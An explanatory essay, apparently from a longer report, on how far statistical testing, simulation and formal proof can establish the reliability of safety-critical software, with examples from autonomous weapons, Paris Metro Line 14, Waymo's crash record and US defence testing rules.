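If the test is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be 95 per cent sure of the next 1,000 hours, the tester needs 19,000 hours without failure. Claiming much more confidence than this requires other evidence, such as the developer's reputation, but that adds only a limited amount. If a development method has produced ten systems in a row that met their targets, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one will do so is 11 in 12.

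According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety integrity level, even though another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

### How much reliability a weapon needs

Measuring software reliability can still be useful despite these arguments. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They deny setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers have often credited the 1993 paper with one. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, writing from a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify the reliability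 of some software, though probably not all.

Many weapons don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini noted in their first paper that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simple, cautious design may protect a force less well against the enemy. They added that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk if it replaces people who often fail.

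Suppose an army would accept one wrongful engagement in 1,000. To show that a weapon meets that standard, it would need 3,000 trials with no wrongful engagements, which is feasible for a cheap drone. With interceptor missiles at, say, $4 million each, the trials would cost $12 billion, so most of them would have to be simulated.

Simulation works best for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could show extreme reliability in 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day and they could simulate each input in a tenth of a second. An air-defence battery makes few decisions to fire, although its radar software handles new data constantly. But faster simulation makes it more important that the test software is trustworthy, including the part that judges whether an answer was right, as Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011. A simulator will not produce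 a ghost track if its designers never thought of one, however many engagements it runs.

### What war does to the assumptions

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent, resemble future use, and test the same system people will later use. War tends to undermine all three conditions.

The M85 bomblet failed far more often in Lebanon than in tests because its trials didn't resemble real use. Even a small share of unfamiliar situations can invalidate a test result. Suppose a drone makes no wrongful attack in 3,000 trials in open country, so its rate there is at most 0.1 per cent. If a tenth of its wartime attacks are in towns, where it picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time, its overall rate is at least 0.5 per cent, five times the limit the tests seemed to establish. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert results from one environment into a prediction for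 another.

More trials can't solve the problem of an enemy who chooses the inputs, because the rule applies only to inputs that arrive by chance. Suppose a recogniser mistakes one pattern in a million for a tank. That would hardly matter if patterns appeared at random, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on as many decoys as he likes.

Test firings are often not independent of one another. If testers fire 300 missiles in groups of ten nearly identical shots, the result is closer to 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Wartime failures can also come in clusters, as when jamming affects every drone in an area.

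Updates change the system itself, and even a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a repair can make a program. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If a company retrains a drone's recogniser every two weeks and wants to show that each version has a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, it needs 7,800 clean trials a year. The company could reasonably argue that most of what it learned about the last version still applies, but it would need evidence for that too.

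### When engineers can list the inputs

Testers don't need to rely on samples if they can try every case. A simple lift controller with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations. If it also has eight internal states, there are 8,192 cases, and a computer could check them all quickly. The hardware could still fail, but every case in the program's logic would have been tested.

A recogniser that outputs only "tank" or "not tank" has an even narrower task. But a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. A narrow task makes complete testing possible only when the machine also has few possible inputs.

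A narrow task can also make it easier to write down what counts as correct behaviour. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A rule such as "The doors never open while the train is moving" is explicit enough for engineers to translate into mathematics. They can then sometimes use a method called formal proof to show that a program obeys the rule for every possible input, including untested ones.

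### What the proof for Line 14 covers

Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, is probably the best-known example. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method. They started with an abstract mathematical description of what the system had to do, including its safety rules, and added detail in stages until they could translate it into program code. At each stage, they proved that the more detailed version was consistent with the one before. The builder, Matra Transport, reported that later tests found no bugs in the proved software.

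The proof shows only that the program's design matches its specification. If the engineers had left a dangerous situation out of the specification, the program could have passed every proof and still been unsafe. The proof also can't show that the brakes will grip, that a sensor will report the train's position correctly or that the computer hardware will work. Other safeguards have to deal with those risks. For instance, doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track, so the software doesn't have to recognise someone who has fallen in front of a train.

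Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can themselves contain mistakes. They wrote in 1993 that proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Line 14, which opened five years later, is quite good evidence that proof can work on a real railway, but it doesn't provide a measured failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

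Parts of a weapon can be treated the same way. A designer might prove that a program never sends the firing signal when the weapon's calculated position is outside an approved area, although that wouldn't help if an enemy had falsified the position. But nobody has a mathematical definition of a farmer that covers every picture of one, so nobody can prove that a recogniser never mistakes a farmer for a soldier. Researchers can prove more limited properties of some neural networks, such as that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label, but this doesn't show that the label was right.

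### Uses that nobody can list

General-purpose models are harder to test because their makers don't know in advance what people will ask them to do. Testers can sample from a list of tasks, but the results support conclusions only about tasks like those on the list. ARMOR 2025, the test of military law and rules of engagement, has 519 questions. If a model answered all of them correctly, testers could conclude that its error rate on questions of that kind was at most about 0.6 per cent, but they would learn very little about how well it reads a ship's manifest.

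General-purpose models get an enormous amount of everyday use, but that use gives a failure rate only if somebody notices the failures. A car crash is hard to miss, while a false sentence in an intelligence report can go unnoticed for years. If nobody recorded which answers were wrong, 30 million prompts can't be counted as 30 million trials without a failure.

An army can greatly reduce this problem by restricting how it uses a model. If the model receives only one type of request and can return only a few fixed commands, testers can sample those requests and apply the same statistics they would use for a specialist system. They would still have to check whether unusual wording or a hidden instruction could change which command the model returns.

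### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best example of a machine-learning system that works under restricted conditions and has been used enough for people to measure its failures. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, than human drivers in the same places. It bases this comparison on crash reports that it must send to the US government and on police data about human drivers.

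The larger reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Such a small count is still informative because the exposure was so large. The exact range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so even at the upper end Waymo's rate would be about 85 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. They kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies had to report even trivial bumps and human drivers don't. They admit this judgement was subjective, but at least two of the three had to agree on each case. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives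 the results.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | Not in these figures | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a death or serious injury | 95% fewer | Not in these figures |

The agreement on injuries is encouraging, but IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo quotes an IIHS official under the heading of research partners. The benefit varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

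None of this yet shows how often the cars kill people. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knew (*Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*). The rule of three helps explain why. IIHS's sample contained no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but the true rate could still be as high as about six per 100 million miles, whereas American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about ten in a billion miles, enough to reveal a large difference. Waymo has retreated from a claim that it was already reducing deaths.

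The result also depends on which drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, because nobody has good enough data on how far they drive to exclude them. A report by Impact NYC instead compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers, and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a much higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) rejects that finding. With so few serious crashes, a slightly different definition of "serious" could change the result. Waymo called its data "unequivocal" in its September announcement, but acknowledges on its methods page that no perfect comparison between human and automated driving exists.

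### School buses and a repair that may have failed

A system with a good average record can also have a systematic fault. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had already updated the software in all the affected cars. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the federal regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

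At least one case involved a human mistake. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which draws on the federal investigation. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

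That incident involved no crash, so it didn't affect the crash rate. The repeated violations are still a warning that the 271 million miles weren't driven by one unchanged system, because the company updated its software along the way. The miles driven before an update are good evidence about the cars' general ability but much weaker evidence about whatever the update changed.

Waymo also chooses the conditions its cars drive in. Quartz (2026) reports that they drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the cities in its comparison get little snow. Waymo's record shows that learned software can do well in open surroundings if its makers restrict where it works and collect enough data. An army can copy some of those restrictions, but it can't operate its drones among real enemies for hundreds of millions of miles before a war.

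### How the United States tests autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addresses several of these problems on paper. The 2023 version requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area their commanders intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator. If developers change a system after its operational tests, they must test it again and check that the change has not weakened its safety features.

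But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and no number of trials. That is understandable, since it covers everything from ship guns to drones and each weapon needs its own standard. As a result, two programmes can satisfy the directive with very different amounts of evidence. Repeating old tests after an update mainly protects against the return of known problems, and it doesn't give the updated version the statistical record that the previous version had built up.

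The Pentagon has fewer people to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut that left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut reduced independent scrutiny of the results. The White House's June 2026 order to revise the directive could also change the testing rules, which was Senator Gallego's concern.

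The bill that would require the Department to report incidents with autonomous weapons would help outsiders check the results, but Congress would also need to know how much the weapons were used. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company publishes its mileage. It could not do so for Waymo's competitors, which have to report their crashes but not how far they drive.
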